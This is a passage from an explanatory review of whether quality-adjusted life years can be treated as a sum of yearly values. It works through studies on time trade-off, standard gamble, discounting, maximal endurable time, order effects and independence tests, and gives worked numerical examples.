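*On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) shows that a person who values life by an ordinary discounted sum does not behave this way. In the paper's example, each year counts for about 10% less than the one before, so T years are worth an amount proportional to 1 − e^(−0.1T). A year with back pain is worth 0.62 of a healthy year at the same date. The last row extends the example to 50 years.

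| Years with back pain | Equally good healthy years | Ratio of years | Ratio of discounted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 7.7 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

This person gives up the last years, which are worth the least, and so will trade many of them for better health. A researcher who simply divides the two durations would conclude that back pain gets worse the longer it lasts, although its value relative to full health never changes.

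The cautious person, by contrast, passes the test, because the weight of 0.49 from the ten-year example is the same at every duration. But this person does not discount at a constant rate, and gives the second year only 0.41 times the weight of the first. So the usual test can reject people who fit the standard reinforcement learning formula and accept people who don't. Attema and Brouwer therefore also define a generalized version, in which the ratio of discounted years must be constant.

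The standard gamble avoids the problem because the imperfect state and the chance of perfect health both last T years, so W(T) cancels and only V(Q) is left. With positive discounting, a sum therefore predicts that time trade-off weights fall as the duration grows, while standard gamble weights stay the same.

### What people answer at different durations

According to Tsuchiya and Dolan, Bleichrodt and Johannesson asked 172 students in Sweden and the Netherlands time trade-off and standard gamble questions, once with 10 years to live and once with 30. On average, the time trade-off weights did not differ between the two durations, but the standard gamble weights were higher for 10 years than for 30, which discounting cannot explain.

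Other standard gamble studies in the same review are also evidence against a fixed weight. McNeil and colleagues asked 25 executives and 12 firefighters about losing their speech. On average they accepted a 14% risk of death to avoid it, but none accepted any risk if they had less than five years to live. Bala and colleagues interviewed 114 elderly people, comparing 1 year with 20 years. Only about a quarter gave answers that fit utility independence, though the others showed no common pattern.

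Sackett and Torrance used the time trade-off to ask 246 members of the public and 29 dialysis patients to value 15 scenarios, ranging from tuberculosis to a kidney transplant, lasting three months, eight years or the rest of their lives. The weights declined with duration, as discounting predicts.

Miyamoto and Eraker's interviews with 64 hospital inpatients are harder to reconcile with a sum. About a quarter would not give up any time to improve their current health if they had less than a year to live, but would give up some if they had longer. Discounting hardly matters within a year, so the ratio of years should come close to the true quality weight. In the back pain example, it would approach 0.62. These patients' answers for periods under a year imply a weight of 1, and Miyamoto and colleagues count them as violating even the general QALY model.

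Attema and Brouwer found sixteen studies of constant proportional trade-off. Six did not reject it, six found lower weights for longer durations, one found higher weights, and three had mixed results. Only four of the sixteen corrected for the declining value of later years.

### Correcting for discounting

To make the correction, researchers have to measure how much each person discounts. Attema and Brouwer (2011), in *Constantly Proving The Opposite?*, did this by asking people to compare two versions of the next 50 years. In one, the person is in full health until some date and then has back pain. In the other, the back pain comes first and ends on that date. The researchers moved the date until the person found the two versions equally good. If this happens at year 20, the first 20 years count as much to that person as the last 30.

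They then asked for time trade-offs at ten durations between 1 and 46 years, and analyzed the answers of 76 of the 83 students who took part. The average weight for back pain ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. The differences were statistically significant with and without the correction, but there was no clear trend. In an earlier experiment with 70 students, Attema and Brouwer had found higher weights at longer durations, again with and without correction.

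Part of the variation came from rounding. When the back pain lasted 39 years, many students chose answers near 20 or 30 healthy years, and when it lasted 26 years, many chose answers near 20. The average weight dipped at both durations. These students may well have had no exact preference to report, so the result is weak evidence that the value of a year with back pain depends on how long the pain lasts. But the spread matters if someone uses the weights, because the difference between 0.72 and 0.81 amounts to 0.9 QALYs over ten years.

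The correction also relies on the assumption being tested, because it compares lives in which health changes and treats the value of each life as a sum over its periods. Someone who dislikes ending in pain will prefer to have the pain first, and so will seem to discount the future less than they do. Attema and Brouwer acknowledge that people may care about the order itself.

Van der Pol and Roux's *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off* (2005) compared 20 years with 50 and found that constant proportional trade-off held both before and after correction. The average correction was only about 0.03, so it is hard to tell which version of the condition describes people better.

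Discounting isn't the only thing that distorts the time trade-off. People may also be loss averse, which means that giving something up weighs more heavily than gaining the same amount. A person who hates to give up years will trade away few of them, which makes the impaired state look better than it is. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, correct for both with the formula

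V(Q) = R / (λ − (λ − 1) × R)

where R is the ratio of discounted years and λ is the extra weight on lost years. Suppose someone finds 8 healthy years as good as 10 impaired ones. Dividing gives a weight of 0.80. Discounting at 3% a year raises it to 0.82, and a λ of 2 then lowers it to 0.70. Among 150 members of the Dutch public, correcting for both generally lowered the weights. When the researchers invited these people to adjust their own weights, they also moved them down.

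### When more time becomes worse than less

Tsuchiya and Dolan describe a 1982 study in which Sutherland and colleagues asked 20 health professionals to value seven states of health lasting three months, eight years or the rest of their lives, and to compare each with death. For some states, up to 75% of them had a *maximal endurable time*: they would accept a limited period in the state but preferred death to a longer one. No correction for discounting can account for this preference, which was more common for worse states.

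A constant reward per year cannot produce this preference. If each year in the state is worth V(Q) and all years have positive weights, every additional year raises the total when V(Q) is positive and lowers it when V(Q) is negative. Discounting makes the later changes smaller but never reverses them.

Negative weights on later years would not help much either. They could describe someone who wants to die at 80 regardless of health, but Miyamoto and colleagues point out that the general QALY model fails if the turning point is absent in one state or comes at a different time in another.

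If the reward for a year in a state depends on how long the person has already been in it, the total can rise at first and then fall. Suppose each of the first five years in severe pain is worth 0.3 and each later year is worth −0.2. The total rises to 1.5 after five years, falls to 0.5 after ten and becomes negative during the thirteenth. For a planner to use this reward, the state must include the number of years already spent in pain.

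Sometimes the cause may be another event during those years. Miyamoto and colleagues mention a patient in almost intolerable health who wanted to live five more years to see his son graduate from high school. If each year is worth −0.1 and the graduation adds 1, four years are worth −0.4, five are worth 0.5 and six are worth 0.4. A fixed yearly value for the state of health is enough here if the graduation gets its own reward.

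### A rule of thumb that makes the test too easy

People with a maximal endurable time often don't give the strikingly uneven answers in a time trade-off that their preferences imply. Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Unic (1996), in *Proportional Heuristics in Time Tradeoff and Conjoint Measurement*, asked 86 female students whether they would rather live 25 or 50 years with metastasized breast cancer. Fifty chose 25 years, but 37 of these 50 gave the longer period the higher value in the time trade-off. On average, these 37 students equated 25 years in the state with about 14 healthy years, and 50 years with about 27.

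The likely explanation is that people asked for a number of healthy years use a rule of thumb and give a fixed share of the number in the question, here a little over half. Doubling the duration then doubles the answer, so the quality weight stays the same and constant proportional trade-off seems to hold. The reversal did not look like a slip, because when the researchers pointed it out to seven of the students, six did not want to change anything.

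The researchers acknowledge that the scenario was unrealistic, since only about 10% of such patients survive for ten years. But a larger study had similar results. Tsuchiya and Dolan describe four groups, totalling 176 students, in which 44% to 71% preferred the shorter of two periods in a severe state. Of the students with this preference, 73% to 94% still gave the shorter period the lower value in the time trade-off. Dolan and Stalmeier (2003), in *The validity of time trade-off values in calculating QALYs*, likewise warn that people who use the rule can appear to satisfy the condition.

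This weakens the evidence from studies that found constant weights. The rule would be especially easy to apply to the 10- and 30-year durations in Bleichrodt and Johannesson's study, and it could explain why only their standard gamble weights changed. Stable time trade-off weights are good evidence of a constant value per year only if the same people also prefer longer periods to shorter ones when asked directly.

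The rule is also a reason to doubt the corrections for discounting. If people take a share of the number they hear, they are not comparing discounted years, so correcting their answers adds an error. Stalmeier and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected weights with ratings from 0 to 10, and the uncorrected weight was closer to the rating for 11 of 13 students. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the group was small and most of the students had given the inconsistent answers described above.

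### Direct choices between durations

In *Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences*, Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues (2024) avoided the rule of thumb by not asking for numbers. They showed 90 economics students seven health states, each lasting 0, 13, 24, 38 or 57 years. The students ranked the five durations of each state and, in separate sessions, chose between them in pairs.

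In the paired choices, 48% of the students had a maximal endurable time for at least one state, and in the rankings 71% did. If each state had a constant value per year, a student would either always prefer more time in it or always prefer less. Only 26 of the 90 students did so for all seven states in the choices, and 23 did in the rankings.

The turning point was most common for a state with extreme pain in which the person can walk but cannot wash, dress or carry out their usual activities. For this state, 43% of students had one in the choices and 49% in the rankings. For the worst state, the figures were 19% and 15%, because most students wanted as little time in it as possible. The preferred duration also became shorter as the states got worse, so a general wish not to grow very old cannot explain the results.

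Some of these answers were probably mistakes. Twenty students made circular choices, preferring a first duration to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. For one state, a third of the answers changed between the two tasks. The share of students with at least one turning point also exaggerates the problem, since one mistake in any of the seven states is enough to include a student. But random mistakes would not depend so strongly on the severity of the state. For each state, the most common pattern was a steady preference for more time or for less, which is compatible with a constant value per year.

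### Choice experiments that estimate a discount rate

Newer valuation studies often replace the time trade-off with a *discrete choice experiment*. People choose between descriptions that combine a state of health with a number of years, and a statistical model finds the quality weights that best explain the choices. Until recently, most of these models counted all years equally. Some now estimate a discount rate r at the same time and value each option at its quality weight multiplied by

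(1 − e^(−rT)) / (e^r − 1)

This is the sum of e^(−r), e^(−2r) and so on up to year T, which makes it a constant-discounting model.

Adding a discount rate seems to bring the results of choice experiments and time trade-offs closer together. *A Direct Comparison Between Discrete Choice With Duration and Composite Time Trade-Off* (Roudijk, Jonker and colleagues, 2024) compared choices made by 970 people in Trinidad and Tobago with time trade-offs made by another 1,079. When the choice model included discounting, its estimate for the worst state was −0.543, within the range of −0.52 to −0.69 from the time trade-off models.

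The discount rates are much less stable. Yu, Street and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal DCE design for modelling nonlinear time preferences in EQ-5D-5L valuation studies*, tested four designs on 942 people in Peru and 988 in Denmark. They found discounting with every design in both countries, but the estimated rates ranged from 1% to 117%. If these are yearly rates, ten years are worth 9.6 times the first year at 1%, and only 1.45 times at 117%. Rates tended to be higher when the third option in each question was immediate death instead of a shorter time in full health. Rates that depend this much on the wording are hard to interpret as people's attitude to the future. The researchers also point to small groups and problems with the quality of the Peruvian data.

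Both experiments are evidence against an undiscounted sum, but they can't show that a discounted sum is right, because their models assume that each state has a single weight. If some people reach a limit after ten years in severe pain, this can only appear in such a model as heavier discounting or a lower weight.

### Which sums the findings rule out

Taken at face value, the findings bear on the two kinds of sum as follows:

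| Finding | Undiscounted sum | Discounted sum with one value per state |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off weights fall with duration | Ruled out | Compatible |
| Standard gamble weights fall with duration | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Patients trade no time when they have less than a year to live | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Time trade-off weights vary after correction for discounting | Ruled out | Ruled out, unless rounding is the cause |
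| More time in a state is better up to a point and then worse | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The last row is the strongest evidence against a discounted sum, because it comes from simple choices and does not require estimating the discount rate. This evidence applies mainly to severe states, and only to some people. For mild states, a discounted sum with a fixed value per year is still a reasonable approximation.

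None of these findings rules out the weakest form of additivity, in which each year can have its own reward function. For a life in constant health, we can always set each year's reward to the change in utility that year brings, and these rewards add up to the right total, even for someone with a maximal endurable time. The findings instead contradict the second of the three claims in the standard formula, that one reward function fits every year.

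Researchers who ask only about constant health also cannot tell why the value of a year changes. Someone may find the sixth year of severe pain unbearable because of the five years of pain before it, or because of something about that particular date. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask about a life with five healthy years and pain starting in the sixth. If the person finds the sixth year bearable in that life, its value depends on what came before, and no set of yearly reward functions can describe that person's preferences.

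## Whether the value of a state depends on what comes before and after it

Researchers can find out in two ways whether a year in severe pain counts the same after five healthy years as after five years of pain.

The first is to have people value a whole health profile, then value each of its states separately, and compare the whole with the sum. Health economists call the value of the whole profile the *direct* or holistic value, and the sum the *composite* value. If the direct value is a number of healthy years, they also call it a healthy-years equivalent. Under the QALY model, the direct and composite values should be equal.

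The second is to test a condition that a sum implies, such as preferential independence or additive independence. The researcher changes part of a profile and checks whether people's resulting preferences are consistent with a sum.

Most studies are of the first kind. They often find that the composite value is higher than the direct value, but a mismatch between the two can have several causes, and only some of them involve additivity.

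### Whole profiles against the sum of their parts

Richardson, Hall and Salkeld (1996), in *The measurement of utility in multiphase health states*, asked 63 women who did not have breast cancer to value three states of health after a mastectomy, and then a 16-year profile that combined them. Towers (2005), in *The Valuation of Health Outcomes Data from Clinical Trials*, describes this profile as five years in a moderate state, ten in a good one and one in a bad one, followed by death. The composite value, calculated from the values of the separate states, was 30% to 50% higher than the value the women gave the whole profile directly, with discount rates of 3% and 9%.

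The bad year alone can hardly explain a gap this large. Suppose the moderate, good and bad states are worth 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 a year. Without discounting, the sum is 3.5 + 9 + 0.3 = 12.8 QALYs. If that is 30% to 50% higher than the direct value, the direct value is between 8.5 and 9.8. Lowering the bad year to 0 removes only 0.3. To close the gap, that year would have to be worth between −4 and −2.7. It seems more likely that the women valued the whole profile less because of how it ended.

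Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997), in *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, interviewed 121 pregnant women who were choosing between two prenatal tests. The women valued separate states as well as eight possible courses of events, which differed in the test, its result, whether a miscarriage followed and how this affected later fertility. Tsuchiya and Dolan report that the composite values again tended to be higher than the direct ones, even for a course of events that did not steadily get worse. Discounting at 5% made no difference.

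An individual woman's values for the states were a poor guide to her value for the whole. Average ratings were easier to predict, and a weighted sum of the ratings of the states explained 82% to 85% of the variation. But the weights were estimated by regression, and Tsuchiya and Dolan note that weighting the states by how long they last, as QALYs do, did not work. This isn't surprising if some of the states are really events, since a miscarriage may matter a great deal to someone however few days it takes.

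Mackeigan, O'Brien and Oh (1999), in *Holistic versus Composite Preferences for Lifetime Treatment Sequences for Type 2 Diabetes*, found no significant difference between the values patients gave directly to whole treatment sequences and the composite values calculated from the separate treatments. They interviewed 101 patients about 30 years of treatment, and 89 interviews were usable. The patients valued eight treatments and four sequences. Tsuchiya and Dolan suspect that the treatments were too similar for their order to matter. Neither the direct nor the composite values matched the order in which the same patients had ranked the sequences, which also makes the agreement less reassuring.

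Janssen, Birnie and Bonsel (2021), in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of the Standard Quality-Adjusted Life Year Model*, studied illnesses that take up only part of a year. Their 82 respondents, members of the public, valued six conditions in two ways:

- Under the standard model, they imagined having the condition for a whole year and said how much healthy time they would give up to avoid it. The researchers then scaled the answer down to the condition's real duration.
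- Under the *annual profile model*, they saw a calendar of a year with the days of illness marked on it, and valued the year as a whole.

People would give up 22% of the year on average to avoid a full year of tonsillitis. At that rate, they would give up 22% of seven days, or 1.5 days, to avoid a week of it. But when they valued a year containing one such week, they were willing to give up 7.7 days. The table converts the published averages for all six conditions into days.

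| Condition | Days of illness | Healthy days given up, according to the sum | Healthy days given up, valued directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute tonsillitis | 7 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Severe gastrointestinal disorder | 10 | 3.3 | 15 |
| Migraine, recurring monthly | 12 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Concussion | 14 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Wrist fracture | 122 | 19 | 20 |
| Severe depression | 183 | 97 | 135 |

The difference was statistically significant for every condition except the wrist fracture. It was small, from 0.017 to 0.033 QALYs for the four short illnesses, but Janssen and colleagues point out that it adds up across patients when an illness is common.

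These results conflict with the QALY sum, but the order of the weeks may not be the reason. The first week of an illness may do more harm than the thirtieth, perhaps because people get used to being ill. The value of a sick week then depends on how many of the other weeks are sick, so additivity fails. The cross-difference is positive because a healthy week is worth more when the other weeks are healthy too.

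For three of the conditions, people gave up more healthy days on average than the illness lasted. This is hard to take literally, because it would make a day of migraine worse than a day of being dead, and a few very large answers could have produced these averages. In the standard valuations, about a fifth of the respondents found the states hard to imagine, compared with 6% for the annual profiles, and respondents agreed much less with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.18 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). The respondents also used one method in group sessions and the other by post, and the paper is inconsistent about which method they used in which setting.

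Other comparisons show that the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the method. In *Preference Measurement for Multistate Health Profiles*, Jacko, Sainfort and Kongnakorn built lifetime profiles of four states each. When 78 students valued four of these profiles by time trade-off, the composite value was 9% to 20% higher than the value they gave the whole profile in every case. When 92 other students used a rating scale, the composite value was too high for two profiles and too low for the other two.

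The direction of the difference also varies with the illness. In Towers's own interviews, direct values tended to be higher than composite ones for irritable bowel syndrome and were consistently lower for aortic aneurysms, with no significant difference for varicose veins. Multiplying all QALYs by the same factor therefore could not correct for it.

### Other reasons why the whole and the sum can differ

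To calculate a composite value, the researcher has to choose a discount rate. Bleichrodt and Filko point out that the studies of this kind all assumed constant discounting, which describes people poorly. If the composite value is too high, people may not value a sequence of states as the sum of its parts, or they may be discounting differently than the researcher assumed.

When MacKeigan, Gafni and O'Brien (2003), in *Double discounting of QALYs*, discounted the composite values from the same diabetes interviews, those values now differed significantly from the direct ones. One reason is that a time trade-off answer already contains some discounting. In the earlier example, ten years with back pain were as good as five healthy years, so the resulting weight of 0.5 correctly gives a total of 5 healthy years. If the researcher then discounts the ten years at 10% a year, the total falls to about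 3.2. MacKeigan and colleagues tried removing the discounting from the weights first, but this reduced the discrepancy only slightly.

The standard gamble may add another error because it tends to give values that are too high. Bleichrodt and Filko argue that this bias affects the direct value once but the composite value once for every part. If a profile has three periods, each truly worth 0.6, and every measured value is 0.1 too high, the composite value is 2.1 instead of 1.8, while the direct value is only 1.9.

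However, this depends on the scale people use for the whole profile. If they value it as a fraction of three healthy periods, they answer 0.7 instead of 0.6, which also comes to 2.1 periods, and the gap disappears. The bias also cannot explain the gaps that Janssen and colleagues and Jacko and colleagues found with the time trade-off. It probably explains less than Bleichrodt and Filko suggest.

A third difficulty is that valuing a long profile is much harder than valuing a single state, so people may take shortcuts. Towers saw signs of this in the interviews. The direct value therefore isn't always the right standard for judging the sum. The sums agreed better than the direct values with people's original rankings of the profiles for irritable bowel syndrome, but the direct values agreed better for aneurysms.

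The way a profile ends may also affect how people value it. Richardson and colleagues suggest that knowing about a future death "casts a shadow over, or devalues, the enjoyment of earlier life years". Towers describes a related study by Hall and colleagues in which people gave lower values to profiles that ended in death from cancer than to those that ended in death from another cause.

A bad death could make a life worse in two ways, and only one is a problem for additivity. The death may be a terrible event that leaves the value of the earlier years unchanged, which a sum can represent by giving the death its own negative reward. Alternatively, knowing about the death may make each good year before it worth less. The loss then grows with the number of good years, whereas in the first case it stays the same. A researcher could tell the two apart by varying the number of good years before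 the same ending.

Even the second version would be compatible with a Markov reward if the state included what the person knows. A year in good health can then have a different reward with a terminal diagnosis than without one. Most real patients know much less about their future than someone reading a complete health profile, so the effect of knowing the future on the value of the present may be largely a product of the interview.

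### Asking about the second state alone

Jacko and colleagues also tested this more directly by asking each student to imagine being in one state of health and to value another state that would begin the next day. If value is a sum, the answer should not depend on the first state.

The new values differed significantly from the students' original ones in 13 of 24 scenarios on the rating scale and in 4 of 12 with the time trade-off. Jacko and colleagues conclude that preferences for a future state depend strongly on the present one. But the pattern on the rating scale raises doubts about this, because ratings changed in the same way whether the imagined present was better or worse. They fell for states that students had first rated at about 0.69, rose for states first rated at about 0.37, and hardly changed for states in between.

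Random error alone could produce this pattern. The researchers chose each student's states because the first ratings were close to certain targets. If a state got into the high group partly because the student happened to overrate it, the second rating will tend to be lower, with or without an imagined present. Asking for a second rating without an imagined present would have shown how much of the change was due to error.

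One effect was too large to explain in this way. The students first rated one state at 0.69, but they rated it at 0.41 when it followed one year of full health and at 0.66 when it followed ten years. This is strange because many of the students said that they found it hard to imagine the difference between one year and ten and had paid little attention to it.

### Why a preference for one order does not refute a sum

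Krabbe and Bonsel (1998), in *Sequence Effects, Health Profiles, and the QALY Model*, reversed the order of good and bad health to see whether people's answers changed. Their 104 students, mostly in medicine, valued 13 states with two versions of the time trade-off:

- In the first version, they chose between ten years in the state and x years in the best imaginable health followed by 10 − x years in the worst.
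- In the second version, the worst years came first and the best years last.

Afterwards, health would return to its present level, so the prospect of death would not make the ten years seem worse. If value is a sum, students should ask for the same number of best years in both versions, apart from any effect of discounting.

Suppose a year in the state is worth 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst health to 1 for the best. A student who does not discount will ask for six years in the best health, whether those years come first or last. A student who discounts at 5% will ask for 5.4 years if they come first and 6.6 if they come last.

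Tsuchiya and Dolan report that, assuming a 5% discount rate for everybody, the two answers agreed for about two-thirds of the students. Most of the others wanted a happy ending, and a few wanted the best years first. Krabbe and Bonsel conclude that one cannot treat a varying profile as a series of periods that are valued and discounted separately.

But these students may just have had other discount rates. Someone who asks for 6.6 best years when they come first and 5.4 when they come last answers exactly as a person would if each year counted 5% more to them than the one before. Tsuchiya and Dolan add that the opposite error is also possible, because the rate that makes a student's two answers agree may not be the student's real time preference. Measuring each person's discount rate separately may not help, because the answers may already reflect how people feel about the order of events,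 as Attema and Brouwer acknowledge and *Time in Health* argues.

The problem is a general one. If value is a sum over two periods, the preference for "a, then b" over "b, then a" is

U(a, b) − U(b, a) = [v₂(b) − v₁(b)] − [v₂(a) − v₁(a)]

Since v₁ and v₂ can be any functions, this difference can have any size and either sign. Wanting the bad years first only means that having good rather than bad health matters more in the second period than in the first. With three or more states, a sum does rule out circular preferences, such as wanting pain before nausea, nausea before fatigue, and fatigue before pain. Nobody in these studies seems to have tested for such preferences.

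Two people can both prefer a bad period followed by a good one to the reverse, but for different reasons. Both assign 0 to two bad periods. One person values a good period at 1 if it comes first and 1.1 if it comes second. The other always values a good period at 1 but adds a bonus of 0.1 if health improves from the first period to the second.

| Profile | Later health counts more | Bonus for improvement |
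|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Bad, good | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Good, bad | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad, bad | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-difference | 0 | −0.1 |

Both people prefer to have the bad period first, and by the same margin, so asking them about the order of one good and one bad period can't distinguish them. But only the first person's values are a sum, because the second person's bonus depends on both periods. The difference appears only when the two mixed profiles are compared with "good, good" and "bad, bad", as in the cross-difference. No choice of weights for the two periods makes the second person's cross-difference zero.

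### Tests of preferential and utility independence

Tests of the conditions under which summing is valid avoid most of these problems, because the researcher does not have to assume a discount rate. Tsuchiya and Dolan describe two studies of preferential independence by Treadwell. In the first, 163 psychology students chose between pairs of 30-year profiles that were identical in one stretch of time, then chose again after that stretch was changed in the same way in both profiles. Preferential independence held in 36 of 42 tests.

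In the second, 67 outpatients with hepatitis C made six such choices, and about two-thirds satisfied the condition. If this is the rate per pair of choices, it is not much higher than the half expected from random answers. Some patients explained that they wanted to get the bad states out of the way, or to be in fairly good health before death. These reasons are consistent with a sum, since someone who gives more weight to later health could also give them, although Tsuchiya and Dolan mention them as signs of sequence effects.

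Spencer and Robinson (2007), in *Tests of utility independence when health varies over time*, used the standard gamble to test the stronger condition of utility independence. They ran five tests in a first study and repeated three of them in a second, with the questions in random order. The two studies had 155 respondents in total, and the condition held in most cases.

These results give some support to a simple formula, but they cannot show that the formula is a sum, because a person who multiplies quality weights would also pass both tests. The samples were also small, and a study with few respondents can easily miss a real violation.

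### Measuring the cross-difference

Spencer (2000), in *Testing the Additive Independence Assumption in the QALY Model*, came closest to measuring the cross-difference itself, in interviews with 29 members of the public. The profiles lasted ten years, had three periods and ended in death. Spencer used the standard gamble to compare two gaps:

- After a good start: the value of good, good, good minus the value of good, medium, bad.
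- After a bad start: the value of bad, good, good minus the value of bad, medium, bad.

Both gaps involve the same change in the second and third periods. If value is a sum, the first period cancels and the gaps are equal, whatever weight a person gives each period. Therefore, neither discounting nor a preference for happy endings that only gives later periods more weight can make the gaps differ.

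Towers reports that the gap was larger after a bad start for 21 of the 29 people. If each person were equally likely to have the larger gap after either start, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The cross-difference is the first gap minus the second, so it was negative for most of these people. They valued later good health more if they had started in bad health, as though it partly made up for the bad start. A simple product of quality weights implies the opposite, that later good health is worth more after a good start.

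This result calls for caution for two reasons. Spencer found no significant difference in a second case, which used a different change to the profiles. The standard gamble could also have produced the first result. Suppose someone values the four profiles by a sum, at 1 and 0.6 after a good start and at 0.7 and 0.3 after a bad one, so both gaps are 0.4. If the standard gamble overstates low values, so that the person's answers are the square roots of the true values, the gaps become 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 and 0.84 − 0.55 = 0.29. The second gap now looks larger, although the true cross-difference is zero. Bleichrodt and Filko point out that Spencer's test is valid only if people follow expected utility theory, and they designed their own test of generalized marginality to avoid that assumption.

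Spencer also used the earlier coin-flip test of additive independence. One gamble gave an even chance of the best or the worst health throughout. The other gave an even chance of the best health followed by the worst, or the worst followed by the best. Additive independence requires indifference between the two, but thirteen people preferred the first gamble, fifteen preferred the second, and only one was indifferent.

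*A test of the QALY model when health varies over time* (Spencer, 2003), the published version of the study, concludes that the first test rejects additive independence for individuals but that the second is equivocal. Tsuchiya and Dolan likewise note that the near-even split could be noise. If the 29 people were indifferent but felt they had to choose, their answers would look much the same.

But the interviews give some reason to think the preferences were real. Spencer asked people what they had considered, and those who chose different gambles had contrasting views of what each one offered. Underweighting the better outcome of a coin flip could explain some of the fifteen choices of the second gamble, which guarantees some time in the best health, but it cannot explain why thirteen people chose the first, which might give them none. If those thirteen meant what they said and were not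 overweighting the better outcome, their cross-differences are positive. The cross-differences of at least some of the fifteen are probably negative, and an average over the whole group would hide both.

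## Why averages can obey a sum that individuals violate

As a group, Spencer's 29 interviewees seemed indifferent between the two coin flips, as a sum requires, but only one of them was indifferent individually. Tsuchiya and Dolan found a similar contrast when they reviewed 20 empirical studies, many with fewer than 100 participants. They concluded that the length and order of health states affect individuals' preferences, but that the assumptions behind QALYs hold much better for averages than for individuals.

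In one of these studies, Pliskin and colleagues asked ten physicians, economists and statisticians how many years they would give up to avoid angina if they had 5 or 15 years to live. Most of the ten violated constant proportional trade-off, but their average trade-offs were similar at the two durations.

Averages do not always fit a sum. For example, the women who valued the 16-year breast cancer profile gave it a much lower value on average than the sum of its parts. Even so, Tsuchiya and Dolan find the overall result encouraging for economic evaluations, which use average values.

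If a sum fits the average, it may or may not describe what each person values, depending on why individuals violate it. Perhaps everyone values life by a sum but makes random mistakes, which averaging removes. Or people may depart from a sum in opposite directions, so averaging hides what they want.

### Bleichrodt and Filko's experiment

Bleichrodt and Filko interviewed 60 students in Rotterdam and analyzed the answers of 57. The students compared gambles whose outcomes were lives made up of three 20-year periods, each spent in one of four health states with EQ-5D values of 1, 0.85, 0.722 and 0.551. The researchers left out severe health states because some people might have a maximal endurable time for them.

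There were three tests of generalized marginality, the form of additive independence that allows for people who do not treat a 50% chance as 50%, and four of utility independence. Each test had two parts. In the first test of generalized marginality, the student chose between two options for the first 20 years:

- the 0.722 state for certain
- full health with probability p, and otherwise the 0.551 state

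The same chance event also decided the student's health in the second period, in the same way under both options. In part 1, the student spent the second period in the 0.722 state with probability p and otherwise in the 0.551 state. In part 2, the student spent it in full health with probability p and otherwise in the 0.722 state. The student always spent the third period in the 0.551 state.

A computer varied p until the student found the two options about equally good. Anyone who values lives by a sum must give the same p in both parts, even if they overweight or underweight probabilities. The method does not allow for loss aversion, however. With the EQ-5D values and expected utility, p is 0.38, since 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 0.551 = 0.722.

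On average, the sum fit the responses well. The median values of p in the two parts were very close in all three tests of generalized marginality, and no difference was statistically significant (p-values above 0.60). For utility independence, one of the four differences was significant. The study had a 90% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.08.

But a difference of 0.08 is large for these questions. A person who multiplied the EQ-5D values instead of adding them would give a p of 0.32 in part 1 and 0.31 in part 2, and 0.47 and 0.49 in the second test of generalized marginality. The averages are therefore consistent with both a sum and this product.

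The results were much worse for individuals. The table shows how many of the 57 students passed or failed all the tests, depending on how large a difference in p counts as a violation.

| | Generalized marginality (3 tests) | Utility independence (4 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests, threshold 0.08 | 4 | 4 |
| Passed all tests, threshold 0.13 | 12 | 14 |
| Failed all tests, threshold 0.08 | 19 | 2 |
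| Failed all tests, threshold 0.13 | 11 | 0 |

### How much of this noise can explain

The thresholds come from Bleichrodt and Filko's estimate of how far apart two answers could be if the person's true p was the same. The computer stopped searching once p changed by less than 0.05 between steps, so each recorded p could be wrong by up to 0.04, and the difference between two of them by up to 0.08. But the researchers calculated that the search alone would produce a difference above 0.04 only about 8% of the time, and a difference of 0.08 less than 0.1% of the time.

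People may also be unsure of their own preferences. To gauge this, the researchers repeated two questions at the end of the interview. The median change in p was 0.06 for one and 0.04 for the other. Allowing another 0.05 for this uncertainty gives the threshold of 0.13.

This allowance is probably too small because half of the students changed their answers by more than the median. Some of those who failed at 0.13 may simply have been inconsistent.

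However, two comparisons suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. First, the counts behind the table imply that slightly more than half of the differences in the tests of generalized marginality were above 0.13, and 0.13 is at least twice the median change when students answered the same question again. Second, the answers to a repeated question had a correlation of 0.63. If students valued lives by a sum, the two parts of a test would measure the same number and should correlate about as well, but the correlations were 0.27, 0.30 and 0.52.

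Utility independence looks better on both measures. About a third of the differences were above 0.13, and the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. Bleichrodt and Filko could not rule out that part of this advantage came from students ignoring whatever the options had in common.

The study had 57 students and repeated only two questions, so this is moderate evidence that many of them really cared how the periods were combined. Bleichrodt and Filko conclude that doctors should not use QALYs to make decisions for an individual patient without first testing that patient's preferences. They also warn that one study with such demanding questions is not conclusive.

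### How opposite preferences cancel out

Suppose Anna and Ben both value a good period at 1 and a bad one at 0, and each sometimes adds a bonus of 0.2 to the total for two periods. Anna adds it if at least one period is good, because she wants to have had some good years. Ben adds it only if both are good, because he wants to carry out plans that take a whole lifetime.

| Profile | Anna | Ben | Average |
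|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Good, bad | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Bad, good | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Bad, bad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-difference | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The average is exactly a sum, with each good period worth 1.1, but neither Anna nor Ben values lives by a sum.

The same thing would happen in Bleichrodt and Filko's first test. If Anna and Ben use the EQ-5D values and apply their bonuses to full health in the first two periods, Anna gives a p of 0.26 in part 1 and 0.38 in part 2, while Ben gives 0.38 in part 1 and 0.26 in part 2. The average is 0.32 in both parts, so a group with equal numbers of Annas and Bens would pass the test perfectly.

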